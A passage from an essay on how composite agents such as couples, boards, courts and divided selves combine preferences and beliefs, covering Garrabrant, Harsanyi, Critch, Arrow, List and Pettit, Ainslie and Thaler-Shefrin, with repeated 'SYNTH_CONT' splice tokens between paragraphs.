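If California were not an option, the couple would choose Boston, with a product of 8 against 3 for Atlanta. But suppose they choose a fallback now, in case the job falls through. With Boston as the fallback, Alice expects 2 and Bob 8.8, a product of 17.6. With Atlanta, Alice expects 2.2 and Bob 8.2, a product of 18.04. They choose Atlanta, because Bob already has a good chance of getting what he wants. This violates independence, since adding the same 80 per cent chance of California to both options has reversed their preference between the other two cities.

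Some readers objected that Bob could compensate Alice instead. Garrabrant had assumed that he couldn't, and chose a decision that would affect the rest of their lives to make this plausible. *The Geometric Importance of Side Payments* points out that payment, where it is possible, often works better than an equal division. Suppose a cake is worth 10 dollars to Bob and 2 dollars to Alice, and half of it is worth half as much to each. Splitting it equally gives Bob 5 dollars' worth and Alice 1. If Bob takes the whole cake and pays Alice 4 dollars, he gains 6 dollars overall and she gains 4.

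### After the coin has landed

The preference for a toss causes a problem once the coin has landed. Suppose Alice is about to get the cake. If the composite applies its rule again, giving her the cake has a product of 0 and another toss has a product of 0.25, so it tosses again. The same thing happens after every toss. The composite would even give up some of the cake for another toss, since the product is above 0 whenever both members have a chance of getting some. If each new toss used up a tenth of the remaining cake, only 12 per cent would be left after 20 tosses.

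Mark Machina answered this kind of argument in 1989 with the example of a mother who has one treat and two children. She prefers tossing a coin to giving the treat to either child outright. Abigail wins the toss. Benjamin then asks for another toss, pointing out that his mother said she prefers a toss to giving Abigail the treat. His mother would reply that he has had his chance. Machina argues that the risk Benjamin took still matters after he has lost. An agent whose preferences violate independence has no reason to choose as if a past risk had never existed.

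The product gives the same answer if the composite applies it to whole plans. Tossing the coin once and accepting the result gives Alice and Bob 0.5 each, a product of 0.25. Tossing again whenever Alice wins the first toss would give her 0.25 and Bob 0.75, a product of 0.1875. A composite that sticks to the better plan never tosses again and never pays. Likewise, the couple refuse if the California job falls through and someone offers to let them switch to Boston for a penny.

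Unlike the composite of Alice and Bob, Machina's mother holds the treat and isn't made up of her children, so Benjamin can complain but cannot undo the result. In a composite, the loser of the toss may hold a veto or half the money, so the members again need an enforceable agreement to stop the loser from using them to undo the plan.

Garrabrant goes further than Machina. He thinks that even if the couple had never discussed Atlanta and Boston before the job fell through, they could reasonably follow the plan they would have made. This is harder to accept, because the plan depends heavily on when the imaginary discussion takes place. Alice would place it before the job fell through, and Bob just after.

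If coherence means conforming to the axioms of expected utility, a composite that prefers the toss is incoherent by definition, but so are many sensible people. *The Sequential Dominance Argument for the Independence Condition of Expected Utility Theory* notes that the standard objection to independence is that it conflicts with preferences that seem rational, such as those the economist Maurice Allais described. Many people prefer a guaranteed million dollars to a gamble with a 10 per cent chance of 5 million, an 89 per cent chance of 1 million and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. They also prefer a 10 per cent chance of 5 million to an 11 per cent chance of 1 million. Independence rules out this combination, because the second choice is just the first with an 89 per cent chance of a million removed from both options. *On The Independence Axiom* compares giving up the axiom to giving up Euclid's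 flat geometry, which turned out not to be the only consistent one.

It seems better to ask what an agent loses by violating an axiom. The firm that went round its cycle of offices lost 300 dollars. A composite that keeps tossing the coin loses most of its cake, but it loses nothing if it tosses once and accepts the result. *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026) describes another test, which Itzhak Gilboa proposed in 2010. The test is to explain the axiom to the people who violated it and ask whether they still think their choice was rational. The firm would presumably want to correct its mistake, while Alice and Bob would probably stand by their decision because they meant to be fair.

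Garrabrant asked one of his critics why Bob can have preferences if the couple can't. The critic answered that a rule like Garrabrant's is a way of making group decisions and shouldn't count as the group's preferences, because it lacks properties we expect preferences to have. The Allais example weakens this answer, since nobody concludes that a person who makes such choices has no preferences.

The couple is harder to predict than an expected utility maximiser, though. Its choice between Atlanta and Boston depends on a job that is no longer available, so past risks are a hidden state, like the division of wealth in a market. An observer who met Alice and Bob after the job fell through, and knew all their tastes but nothing about California, would expect them to move to Boston.

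## Members with different beliefs or different patience

Harsanyi's theorem assumes that a composite's members all use the same probabilities, but real members rarely do. Two founders who both want their firm to grow may disagree about whether customers will like its product. Members also differ in patience, so one may want a small profit this year while another would wait ten years for a larger one. Either difference makes it hard for a composite to be consistent and also do what all its members want.

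### A duel that both men want

*Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes* (Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler, 2004) describes two gentlemen who have agreed to fight a duel, though either can still back out. Each assigns utility 1 to winning, 0 to having no duel, and −5 to losing, which is fatal. If each is 85 per cent sure that he will win, he expects 0.85 × 1 − 0.15 × 5 = 0.10 from fighting, so both prefer the duel.

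Suppose the two men form a composite with its own probability that the first man will win and a utility function that is a weighted sum of theirs. With equal weights, a victory for either man is worth 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 5 = −2, so the composite calls off the duel whatever it believes about who would win. It will fight only if it nearly adopts one man's beliefs and wishes, giving him more than five sixths of the total weight and more than a five in six chance of winning.

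The same problem arises with much less at stake. Suppose Alice thinks the chance of rain tomorrow is 0.9, Bob thinks it is 0.1, and each cares only about their own cake. A ticket that gives Alice a cake if it rains is as good to her as a lottery that gives her a cake with a known probability of 0.9, and Bob doesn't care which she has. If the composite is indifferent whenever both members are, and it gives Alice's utility any weight, it must think the chance of rain is 0.9. If it gives Bob's utility any weight, the same reasoning about a ticket for Bob implies that it must think the chance is 0.1. It can't think both, so it must give one of them no weight.

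Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979) proved a theorem of this kind about procedures for group decisions in *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making with Separate Aggregation of Beliefs and Values*. They assumed that the group's beliefs depend only on the members' beliefs and its values only on the members' values. They also assumed that the group adopts any belief its members all share, and that its decisions are always Pareto optimal. The only procedures that meet these conditions are dictatorial about beliefs, meaning that the group adopts one member's probabilities and ignores everyone else's. In 1995 Philippe Mongin proved a similar impossibility result within Leonard Savage's version of decision theory, in which probabilities are personal degrees of belief.

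One exception is when the members share their beliefs, because Harsanyi's weighted sum then works. Another is when they share their tastes, because the composite can then average their probabilities. For example, two doctors may both care only about whether a patient recovers but disagree about how likely each drug is to help. If the composite averages their probabilities, its expected utility for each drug is the average of theirs, so it will choose a drug that both doctors prefer. Most members differ in both beliefs and tastes, so neither exception applies to them.

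### Agreeing for incompatible reasons

The duellists' estimates of their own chances of winning add up to 170 per cent, so they cannot both be right. They agree to fight only because their opposite wishes and opposite beliefs cancel out. Mongin called this "spurious unanimity", which the obituary *Philippe Mongin* counts among his important contributions. Gilboa and colleagues argue that a society need not adopt a preference that its members share only for such reasons. They claim only that the men's agreement is no argument for holding the duel, not that someone should stop it.

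They compare this with a case from Howard Raiffa, in which a decision maker consults several experts about how likely and how desirable various outcomes are. All the experts may recommend plan A over plan B, even though plan B comes out ahead if the decision maker averages their probabilities and their utilities. Raiffa thought the decision maker should follow the averages.

Gilboa and colleagues therefore weaken Harsanyi's condition. The composite must share its members' indifference between two options only if the members also agree on the probability of every event that affects the result. The weaker condition covers a fair coin toss for a cake, but not the duel or the tickets for rain. They prove that the composite's utility function and probabilities are then each a weighted sum of its members'. With equal weights, Alice and Bob's composite would put the chance of rain at 0.5. Gilboa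 and colleagues welcomed this result partly because, if combining everyone's views were impossible, a president with a narrow majority might feel free to ignore the minority.

Averaging beliefs has a drawback when the members learn something new. *Fully Bayesian Aggregation* (Dietrich, 2021) shows this with another version of the duel, in which the second man may have a better weapon. The first man wins only if he is stronger and the weapons are equal.

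| | First man stronger | Second man stronger | Second man has a better weapon |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First man's probabilities** | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| **Second man's probabilities** | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.70 |
| **Average** | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.40 |

Now everyone learns that the weapons are equal. A rational agent responds by deleting the last column and scaling up the others until they add up to 1. If the composite does this to its own averages, its probability that the first man will win rises from 0.50 to 0.50/0.60, or 0.83. But if each man updates first, their probabilities become 0.94 and 0.50, and the new average is 0.72. In Dietrich's version the second man doesn't mind dying, so a composite that averages their utilities will accept the duel if it is more than 80 per cent sure that the first man will win. It therefore fights only if it averages before the news arrives, and anyone who controls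 that timing could exploit this.

Dietrich's solution is to combine the probabilities geometrically, by multiplying them, taking the square root, and rescaling the results to add up to 1. The first man thinks he is 17 times as likely to be the stronger as the weaker, while the second thinks the two are equally likely. The geometric rule makes the ratio the square root of 17, or about 4.1. News about the weapons doesn't change either man's ratio, so it doesn't change the composite's. With ordinary averaging, the same news would lower the ratio from 5 to 2.6. Dietrich proves that a composite must combine beliefs geometrically and utilities by a weighted sum if it is to update correctly, respond continuously to its members' preferences, and share their indifference whenever they have the same beliefs about everything.

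That last condition is weaker than the one Gilboa and colleagues use, because Dietrich thinks theirs still allows some spurious agreement. Suppose everyone in a group is sure that leaving the European Union would harm the British economy. Some believe this because they think government advisers said so and were telling the truth. Others believe it because they think the advisers denied it and were mistaken. They agree on the probability of harm only because they disagree about both what the advisers said and whether it was true. Dietrich conjectures that a composite that met the stronger condition and updated correctly would have to take all its beliefs from one member.

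It can also be hard to tell whether an agreement is spurious. Someone who accepts a bet on rain may think rain is likely, or may enjoy winning more on a wet day. As Dietrich notes, we can't tell which is true from the choice alone unless we assume that a prize is equally good in all circumstances. A composite that disregards spurious agreement must therefore make that assumption or ask its members what they believe.

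### A plan that settles bets

The case for ignoring spurious agreement is strongest when a judge or a parent decides on behalf of other people. It is less persuasive if Alice and Bob are designing the composite themselves, since each would expect to do better under a different design. Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, worked out what they should want in that case. He had in mind two countries or companies that build one AI system to act for both.

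*Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) gives an example in which Alice and Bob have a robot and a cake whose colour neither of them has seen. Each values a whole cake at 30, half a cake at 20, and no cake at 0, and neither cares about its colour. Alice is 90 per cent sure the cake is red, and Bob is 90 per cent sure it is green. If the robot always splits the cake, each gets 20. If it instead gives the whole cake to Alice when the cake is red and to Bob when it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. Both prefer the second plan, which is in effect a bet on the colour.

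No composite that maximises a fixed weighted sum can carry out this plan. Whatever the cake's colour, the composite splits it if Alice has between one third and two thirds of the total weight, and gives her all of it if she has more than two thirds. If she has exactly two thirds, the composite is indifferent between these options, so it could choose between them by colour, but Bob would never get more than half.

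Critch's theorem describes what a Pareto optimal plan does instead. At every step, it chooses the action that maximises

w_A × P_A × E_A + w_B × P_B × E_B.

w_A is Alice's starting weight, P_A is the probability she gave in advance to everything the composite has observed since (given its actions), and E_A is her expected utility from the action under her updated beliefs. The other three terms are the corresponding quantities for Bob.

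The proof starts from the fact that any point on the Pareto frontier maximises some weighted sum of the members' expected utilities. Before anyone has seen the cake, Alice's expected utility is 0.9 times her utility if it is red plus 0.1 times her utility if it is green. For Bob, the probabilities are reversed. So the plan for a red cake maximises a sum in which Alice's utility is multiplied by 0.9 times her starting weight and Bob's by 0.1 times his.

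Suppose they start with equal weights and the cake turns out to be red. Alice's weight becomes 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 and Bob's 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05, or 0.9 and 0.1 after rescaling. Giving Alice the whole cake is now worth 0.9 × 30 = 27, splitting it is worth 20, and giving it to Bob is worth 3. If a new cake arrives every day and they disagree about each one in the same way, a second red cake raises Alice's weight to 0.988, while a green one makes their weights equal again.

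The composite is carrying out the plan that Alice and Bob chose at the start, but from outside its values seem to change. Before the first cake, it would have been indifferent about which of them got a present they would enjoy equally. After a red cake, it gives the present to Alice. Its choice depends on a hidden state, the record of who predicted what, which is like the division of wealth in a market. If Alice and Bob had agreed about the colour, both weights would have been multiplied by the same number, and the composite would have followed Harsanyi's fixed sum.

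The plan avoids the impossibility theorems because it has no single probability for red. One can still describe the composite as thinking that red and green are equally likely, but then its utility function must depend on the colour, with Alice's cake counting nine times as much as Bob's if the colour is red and a ninth as much if it is green. Its behaviour would fit equally well with a description in which it thinks red has a one in four chance and the utilities are rescaled to compensate.

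Critch also describes the composite as acting like a single agent that is unsure which of two packages of beliefs and values is correct. Either the world works as Alice believes and her wishes are the ones that ought to count, or the same is true of Bob. A red cake is evidence for Alice's beliefs, and since her values are in the same package, it is also evidence for them. Critch suggests that a person whose mind worked roughly like this might feel that observing the world had helped to answer a moral question. This is speculation, but it describes how a change in someone's beliefs about the facts could look like a change in their values.

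The bet on the cake is also a mild version of the duel. Splitting the cake produces a total utility of 40, while the bet always produces 30, so anyone who weights Alice and Bob equally and has a single opinion about the colour will prefer the split. A composite that followed Critch's rule with equal weights would also fight the duel if the only alternative were to call it off, because it would count each man's own expectation of 0.10. Critch therefore disagrees with Gilboa and colleagues about whose beliefs should be used to judge the plan, and members who choose a composite for themselves can only use their own beliefs.

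Critch's assumptions are demanding, however, because Alice and Bob must know each other's beliefs and still disagree. In practice, Bob's willingness to bet heavily on green should make Alice wonder whether he has seen the cake. Critch suggests that she might give up some of her weight in return for his information. He also points out that members may misreport their beliefs as well as their utilities. His theorem, like Harsanyi's, does not specify the starting weights.

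A member who loses a bet has a reason to break the deal, just as the loser of a coin toss does. Critch and Russell accept that such contracts help only if the members will still uphold them after the bets are settled. When the deal covers several cakes, a member who loses the first few has less and less to gain by staying in it.

### Patient and impatient members

Members can agree about every fact and still differ in patience. Economists measure patience with a discount factor, the number that a reward's value is multiplied by for each day of delay. Suppose a couple will receive a reward that they have to enjoy together. One partner has a discount factor of 0.9 and the other 0.5, and the couple, as a composite agent, values each option at the average of their two valuations.

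| Days of delay | Patient member | Impatient member | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| 2 | 0.81 | 0.25 | 0.53 |
| 3 | 0.729 | 0.125 | 0.427 |

If the couple is offered 10 units of utility today or 13.7 tomorrow, it takes the 10, because 13.7 tomorrow is worth only 13.7 × 0.7 = 9.59 today. But if both rewards are a day later, it prefers to wait, because 10 units tomorrow are worth 7 and 13.7 in two days are worth 13.7 × 0.53 = 7.26. Neither member is inconsistent in this way. The patient one would wait for the 13.7 in both cases, and the impatient one would take the 10 in both.

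The couple's preference changes because the impatient member cares so little about distant days. With a delay of one day, the patient member's valuation is 1.8 times the impatient member's, and with a delay of two days it is 3.24 times the impatient member's. The longer the delay, the more the patient member's valuation determines the average.

This exposes the couple to a money pump. Suppose it is due to receive 10 units tomorrow. Today it would pay 0.1 to exchange them for 13.7 the day after. Tomorrow, if it averages again from the new starting point, it would pay another 0.1 to exchange the 13.7 for 10 immediately. It would then have the 10 units it was originally due, but would have paid 0.2 for the two exchanges.

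Economists call such a pattern present bias, and they also find it in individuals, whose choices often fit a hyperbolic discount curve. Jackson and Yariv (2014), in *Present Bias and Collective Dynamic Choice in the Lab*, proved that adding up the utilities of people who share the same stream of consumption always produces present bias if they differ at all in patience. In *Collective Dynamic Choice*, they proved that any method of combining the members' utility functions that is Pareto efficient and has no dictator must be time inconsistent. These results depend on the members sharing consumption. If the couple could divide the reward, the impatient member could take more of it early and the patient member more of it later, which might suit both.

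Jackson and Yariv also ran laboratory experiments in which participants acted as "social planners" and made such choices for a group. Three quarters of the planners showed a present bias, and fewer than 2 per cent were consistent over time. About a third chose as if they were adding up the members' utilities, while the others seemed to care also about how the benefits were distributed. The averaging in the couple's table therefore exactly models only a minority of these planners, but nearly all of them showed the inconsistency it predicts.

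The couple can escape the money pump in the same way as Alice and Bob, by making one plan and keeping to it. Under the plan it makes today, tomorrow's weights are proportional to 0.9 and 0.5, so the patient member has 64 per cent of the total and the couple still prefers to wait for the 13.7. The discount factor works like probability in Critch's rule. A member with a discount factor of 0.5 values tomorrow like someone who thinks it has only an even chance of coming, and loses weight relative to the patient member with each new day that comes.

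After ten days, the patient member already has more than 99 per cent of the weight, so the impatient member will want to start again with equal weights. If the couple agrees, it will be averaging afresh again and can be money-pumped again.

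## Committees that decide by majority vote

A committee that decides by majority vote only has to ask which of two options each member prefers. It doesn't have to measure how much each member wants things, as a weighted sum does, and no single member can block everyone else, as one can with a veto. But the committee's preferences can be inconsistent even when every member's are consistent. For example, majorities can prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A.

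### A board that goes round in circles

Suppose three directors rank the offices A, B and C as follows.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Director 1 | C | B | A |
| Director 2 | B | A | C |
| Director 3 | A | C | B |

Directors 1 and 2 prefer B to A, directors 1 and 3 prefer C to B, and directors 2 and 3 prefer A to C. Each director's ranking is transitive, yet the board's preferences form a cycle. The Marquis de Condorcet discovered this paradox in 1785. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) points out that each voter has a best option but the group has none, because for every option, a majority prefers another.

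This cycle cost the firm 300 dollars. If two of the three directors think each move is worth 100 dollars of the firm's money, the board approves every move. Unlike the members of a veto committee, each director is outvoted once per round, and all three would rather have stayed in A and kept the money.

The firm loses less if the directors know that exactly three offers are coming. Director 1 will then realise that moving from B to C leads to A, the office she likes least. She and director 2 will vote to stay in B, and the firm will pay only 100 dollars.

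Suppose the firm has no office yet, and the board votes on two offices and then compares the winner with the third. If it starts with A and B, B wins and then loses to C. If it starts with B and C, C wins and then loses to A. The office that enters the voting last wins, so a chair who sets the order chooses the office. Directors can try to prevent this by voting tactically. For example, director 2 can help A beat B in the first vote so that A will go on to beat C. But a chair who expects such tactics can still get any of the three offices by choosing a different order. An outsider who knows the directors' preferences therefore can't predict the firm's choice without knowing the order of the votes.

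### How far an agenda setter can lead

With more options, the person who sets the agenda has even more power. Suppose Alice, Bob and Carol jointly own 90 dollars and vote on how to divide it. Each votes for whichever division gives them more, and Alice makes the proposals.

| | Alice | Bob | Carol | Votes in favour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting division | 30 | 30 | 30 | |
| First proposal | 0 | 45 | 45 | Bob and Carol |
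| Second proposal | 1 | 0 | 89 | Alice and Carol |
| Third proposal | 88 | 2 | 0 | Alice and Bob |

After three votes Alice has nearly everything. In the third vote she could instead have proposed giving herself and Bob 10 dollars each and burning the other 70. This would also have passed, since she and Bob would both have gained compared with the second division, but all three would have ended up worse off than at the start.

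In *Intransitivities in multidimensional voting models and some implications for agenda control*, McKelvey (1976) showed that such power is normal when options differ in more than one respect. In his model, each option is a point in a space of two or more dimensions, and each member has a favourite point and prefers points closer to it. Except in rare symmetrical cases, a series of majority votes can lead from any point to any other. An agenda setter who knows everyone's preferences can therefore get any result if the members vote sincerely. In *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models*, McKelvey (1979) extended the theorem to a much wider class of preferences and noted that the final result may not even be Pareto optimal.

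The theorem does not apply if all the options lie on one line. Suppose a committee is deciding only how much to spend, and each member has a favourite amount and likes other amounts less the further they are from it in either direction. Duncan Black proved in 1948 that, with an odd number of members, the median member's favourite amount beats every other amount. Miller (2014), in *The Spatial Model of Social Choice and Voting*, adds that if members care only about distance from their favourites, the majority's preferences are exactly the median member's. Such a committee has a utility function, namely the median member's.

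To see what changes in two dimensions, suppose the three directors each want the office as close to home as possible, and their homes form a triangle with sides of 3, 4 and 5 miles. If every line with no more than half of the homes on either side passed through a single point, that site would beat every other. These lines don't all meet at one point, so every site loses to some site further from the centre. By proposing such sites one after another, the chair can move the office as far out as she likes, and from far enough away the board will accept any site she wants that is much closer in.

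However, this can take many votes. Miller measures the difficulty by the size of the yolk, the smallest circle that touches all the lines. Here its radius is 1 mile. One vote can move the office at most two radii further from the yolk's centre, so moving it from the centre to a site 10 miles away takes at least five votes. Getting there in close to five votes requires proposals that jump back and forth across town. Feld, Grofman and Miller conclude that it is much easier to move a committee towards the centre than away from it, and that plausible agendas will probably end there. Real committees also often restrict proposals, for instance by voting on one issue at a time. McKelvey's theorem is therefore good evidence that most committees have no option that a majority likes best, but weaker evidence that their decisions wander.

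### Arrow's theorem

Other voting rules avoid cycles, but they have different costs. In 1951 Kenneth Arrow asked whether any rule for turning the members' rankings into a group ranking could meet five conditions:

- It works whatever rankings the members have.
- It always produces a complete ranking, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle.
- If every member prefers x to y, so does the group.
- The group's preference between x and y depends only on how the members rank those two.
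- No member is a dictator, whose preferences the group adopts whatever the others want.

Arrow proved that no rule meets all five if there are at least three options and more than one member.

A composite has to give up at least one condition. It can give up the first if its members always disagree along a single dimension, because majority voting then works. The third is the hardest to give up, because members would have little reason to stay in a group that ignored even their unanimous wishes. A firm with a single owner in charge gives up the fifth.

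If the group gives up the fourth condition, it can decide by counting points. Suppose a first choice earns 2 points, a second choice 1 and a third choice 0. Three members rank A first, B second and C third, while two rank B first, C second and A third. B wins with 7 points to A's 6, although three of the five members like A best. If C drops out, A wins by three votes to two. B's supporters therefore have a reason to keep C on the list, even though no member ranks it first.

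Arrow considered rules that use only rankings, because he thought it made no sense to add one person's utility to another's. His theorem doesn't apply to Harsanyi's weighted sum, which also uses the strength of the members' preferences.

### Three judges and two premises

Majorities can be just as inconsistent about facts. *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit, 2002) discusses an example from the legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager, in which a court must find a defendant liable if and only if there was a valid contract and the defendant breached it.

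| | Valid contract? | Breach? | Liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | Yes | No | No |
| Judge 2 | No | Yes | No |
| Judge 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| **Majority** | **Yes** | **Yes** | **No** |

Each judge reasons correctly, but the majority accepts both premises and rejects the conclusion that follows from them. List and Pettit call this the discursive dilemma. It can also develop over time. A political party might vote in January to cut taxes and in June to spend more on defence. When it has to vote on other spending in September, only some answers will be consistent with its earlier decisions.

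The problem isn't confined to majority voting. List and Pettit proved that no rule for combining judgements on such linked questions can meet three conditions and always give the group a complete and consistent set of views that includes everything those views imply. The conditions are:

- *Universal domain*: the rule accepts any combination of views, as long as each member's own views are complete and consistent and include what they imply.
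- *Anonymity*: it does not matter which member holds which views.
- *Systematicity*: the group's answer to each question depends only on the members' answers to that question, and in the same way for every question.

The table is enough to prove this for three judges. Anonymity and systematicity mean that whether the court accepts a proposition depends only on how many judges accept it. "Valid contract", "breach" and "not liable" each have two votes, so the court must accept all three or reject all three. Accepting all three is inconsistent. If the court rejects all three, it must accept "liable", because it needs a view on liability. But "liable" implies a valid contract, which the court has rejected.

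One way out, and the example List and Pettit prefer, is to vote only on the premises and derive the conclusion from them. The court then finds the defendant liable, although two of the three judges disagree. This gives up systematicity, because the judges' views on liability no longer count. It also requires the group to agree on which questions are premises. The court could equally restore consistency by keeping "not liable" and rejecting one of the premises, so whoever classifies the questions has some of the power of an agenda setter.

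In a more extreme example, three workers who own their company consider giving up a pay rise to buy a guard against electrocution. They agree to do so if and only if the danger is serious, the guard is effective and the loss of pay is bearable. Each worker doubts a different one of these claims, so all three oppose the sacrifice. But each claim has the support of two workers, so voting on each claim separately commits the group to the sacrifice.

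### Whether the group has a mind of its own

A group that votes on premises can thus hold a view that most or even all of its members reject. List and Pettit (2008), in *Group Agency and Supervenience*, infer that one can't generally tell what a group thinks about a question from what its members think about it. Suppose that in a second court, two judges reject both premises and the third accepts both. The judges' opinions on liability are again two to one against, but this court, unlike the first, finds the defendant not liable. The verdicts differ because the judges' views on the premises differ. List and Pettit see this as a kind of autonomy, and it matters for their conditions for agency because a group needs coherent beliefs to act on.

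*Group Agency* draws a stronger conclusion, that facts about a group agent are not readily reducible to facts about its members. Sylvan (2012), in *How to Be a Redundant Realist*, argues that this doesn't follow. Anyone who knows the rule and how the judges voted on both premises can work out either court's verdict. The judges' opinions about liability aren't enough to determine the verdict, but it still depends only on the judges and the rule.

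List and Pettit accept that group agency isn't mysterious and that the members' judgements, taken together, determine the group's. Their case is stronger for groups without a fixed rule. Pettit favours a procedure in which members learn that their votes conflict, discuss the conflict and decide which answer to change. In the first court, they might reject the contract, reject the breach or accept liability. The original votes don't determine which, so an observer has to ask what would make the court's views coherent, as one would with a person. The observer could also follow the judges' discussion, but that would take much more work.

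Moen's *Redundant Group Agency* raises a harder problem. Members who care about the conclusion have a reason to lie about the premises. Judge 1 believes that the contract was valid but that the defendant didn't breach it. If she also votes that the contract was invalid, the court finds it invalid and the defendant goes free. The court then holds a belief that two of its three judges think is false, and only judge 1's motives explain why.

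In Moen's example, all three members of a political party believe that greenhouse gases cause global warming, but two oppose policies to reduce emissions. Those two vote to deny that the gases cause warming, so the party denies what every member believes. Their honest votes would already have blocked the policy, so lying only protects them against others changing their minds. Moen argues that an agent's beliefs should respond to evidence, and that observers who treat the party as an agent will fail to predict its denial.

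List and Pettit anticipated strategic voting and, as Moen reports, argue that a group should be organised so that honesty serves its members' interests. This is guaranteed if the group decides each question separately and extra support for a claim never causes the group to reject it. But when the questions are linked, the only rules that guarantee this are dictatorial or ignore unanimous views. List and Pettit therefore hope to change what members want, for example by rewarding honest reasoning with esteem, though they admit this is difficult. Moen replies that a theory of real groups can't rely on such ideal members.

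The reply is more convincing for parties than for courts, where judges often have to publish reasons that other lawyers criticise. Even the party remains partly predictable as an agent. If it keeps its views consistent, its denial of global warming will affect how it votes on flood defences next year. But new evidence probably won't change its mind.

### Gaps, cycles and lost power

The three directors' rankings can produce gaps or cycles, depending on the voting rule. If each director has a veto, at least one of them blocks each move between offices, and the firm stays where it is. If a majority decides, every move in the cycle passes.

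Requiring a larger majority can prevent cycles and contradictions, but it can also leave the group without a decision. A director with a transitive ranking must oppose at least one step in any cycle of three, so the steps can't all have the support of more than two thirds of the board. Requiring more than two thirds therefore prevents cycles among three options, and four options require more than three quarters. List proved a parallel result for judgements in 2001: a group that votes on k questions never contradicts itself if it accepts only claims that more than (k − 1)/k of its members support. With three questions before the court, all three judges must therefore agree on a claim for the court to accept it, and in the contract case they don't all agree on any of the questions.

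A rule that prevents both gaps and cycles has to overrule two of the three directors, because whichever office it puts first, two of them prefer the same alternative. If it puts C first, for example, directors 2 and 3 would both rather have A but can't get it. Counting points ties the offices at 3 points each, so whoever breaks the tie chooses the office.

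## The single mind as several agents

The parts of a mind are harder to identify than the directors on a board, who can be counted and asked what they want. A person working at midnight may want both to continue and to go to bed, but nobody can question the part behind each wish separately. A theory that divides one person into several agents therefore has to specify what the parts are and how they interact. It is useful only if it predicts behaviour that a single utility maximiser would not show.

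The idea is old. *The modular mind and psychiatry* recounts that Plato compared reason to a charioteer struggling with one disciplined horse and one impulsive horse. Minsky's society of small processes is a recent version, and economists and psychologists have built others that make more definite predictions.

### Successive selves

In the psychiatrist George Ainslie's theory, a person is in effect a different agent at different times, such as nine in the morning and five in the afternoon. These agents have the same tastes, but each is in control only briefly and gives extra weight to whatever is available soon.

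Ainslie assumes that people discount future rewards along a hyperbola. A reward of size A that is D hours away has a present value of

A / (1 + kD),

where k measures impatience. The value falls steeply over the first few hours of delay and then levels off.

The Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of Ainslie's *Breakdown of Will* illustrates the problem through the example of someone like the writer John Cheever, who plans in the morning to have a productive evening and then drinks in the afternoon. Suppose a drink at 5 pm is worth 6 to him, an evening's work is worth 10 when he finishes it at 9 pm, and k is 1/4.

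| Time of judgement | Value of the drink | Value of the work |
|---|---|---|
| 9 am | 6/3 = 2 | 10/4 = 2.5 |
| 3 pm | 6/1.5 = 4 | 10/2.5 = 4 |
| 5 pm | 6/1 = 6 | 10/2 = 5 |

Until 3 pm the writer prefers to work, and after that he prefers to drink. If he discounted by a constant percentage per hour, the values of both options would grow in the same proportion during the day and he would never change his mind. The couple with two discount factors reversed its preference because its members differed in patience, whereas the writer's selves are all equally impatient.

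The morning self could lock the drinks cabinet and give away the key. Ainslie is more interested in what the writer can do without such help, by adopting a personal rule. Suppose that at 5 pm he believes today's choice will set a precedent, so that he will make the same choice on all seven days of the week. The discounted values add up to 8.23 for a week of drinks and 8.42 for a week of work, so he works. Today's drink is still worth more than today's work, but work is worth more on each later day, and those gains together exceed today's loss.

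John and David's contract about pizza needed someone to enforce it, but Ainslie holds that a personal rule enforces itself. The 5 pm self keeps it because a lapse would destroy his reason to expect six more evenings of work. The rule fails if the writer has broken it so often that he no longer expects to keep it tomorrow, because his choice today then affects only today, and he drinks. He may also make an exception for his birthday, and then look for other exceptions.

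The same rewards can therefore lead to a sober week or a drunken one, depending on what the writer expects of himself. Ainslie accepts this in *"Eyes Open" Self Control*, where he writes that such bargaining does not let us predict unique preferences from a person's prior incentives. His theory is much better at predicting the morning plan and the afternoon temptation than at predicting whether the writer will keep a given rule.

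### A planner and many doers

None of Ainslie's selves is responsible for the person's life as a whole. *An Economic Theory of Self-Control* (Thaler and Shefrin, 1981) makes a separate agent, the planner, responsible for it. The other agents are doers, one for each period. In the working paper of the same title (Shefrin and Thaler, 1978), each doer decides how much to spend in its own period and cares about nothing else. The planner spends nothing but cares about the satisfaction of every doer. If each period is a year, a 60-year adult life has 60 doers and one planner. Without restraint, the first doer would borrow against all the person's future income and spend everything at once.

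The planner can prevent this by imposing rules, such as a ban on borrowing. It can also change what the doers want, for example by making them feel guilty when they spend. Shefrin and Thaler assume that guilt makes spending less enjoyable, so the planner uses no more of it than necessary. Suppose a student has 300 dollars for three weeks. If a friend holds the money and gives her 100 dollars a week, she can spend each week's money without guilt, but she can't pay for an expensive bicycle repair in the first week. She could pay for the repair if she relied on guilt instead, but she would enjoy every meal out a little less.

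Shefrin and Thaler compare the planner to the owner of a bank who hires someone to approve loans. Interviews may identify bad borrowers better than a scoring formula. But the employee doesn't keep the profits and may become careless or dishonest, so the owner may insist on the formula even if the employee's judgement is excellent. A bank can also let the employee overrule the formula in borderline cases, much as a household might forbid all borrowing except for a house or a car.

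The model predicts that people will sometimes pay to have fewer options, which a standard consumer never does. For many years, Americans saved in Christmas clubs, which paid no interest, even though ordinary savings accounts did. Shefrin and Thaler also mention students who refused subsidised loans at 3 per cent, even though they could have put the money in a savings account for a sure gain. This is good evidence that people restrict themselves, but it doesn't favour planners over successive selves, since Ainslie's morning self would also want to restrict the afternoon self.

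The planner's real purpose in a planner-doer model is to explain why a person is right to restrain his later choices. Suppose a man shopping at 3 pm wants fish for dinner but knows that he will want meat by dinner time. The change of taste alone gives him no reason to buy fish. But if he knows that he always orders too much in restaurants because he is hungry and the food smells good, he has a reason to act on his earlier preference, because he trusts it more. The planner represents that judgement. However, the model can't guarantee that the judgement is sound, and a miser might be better off if the doers won more often.

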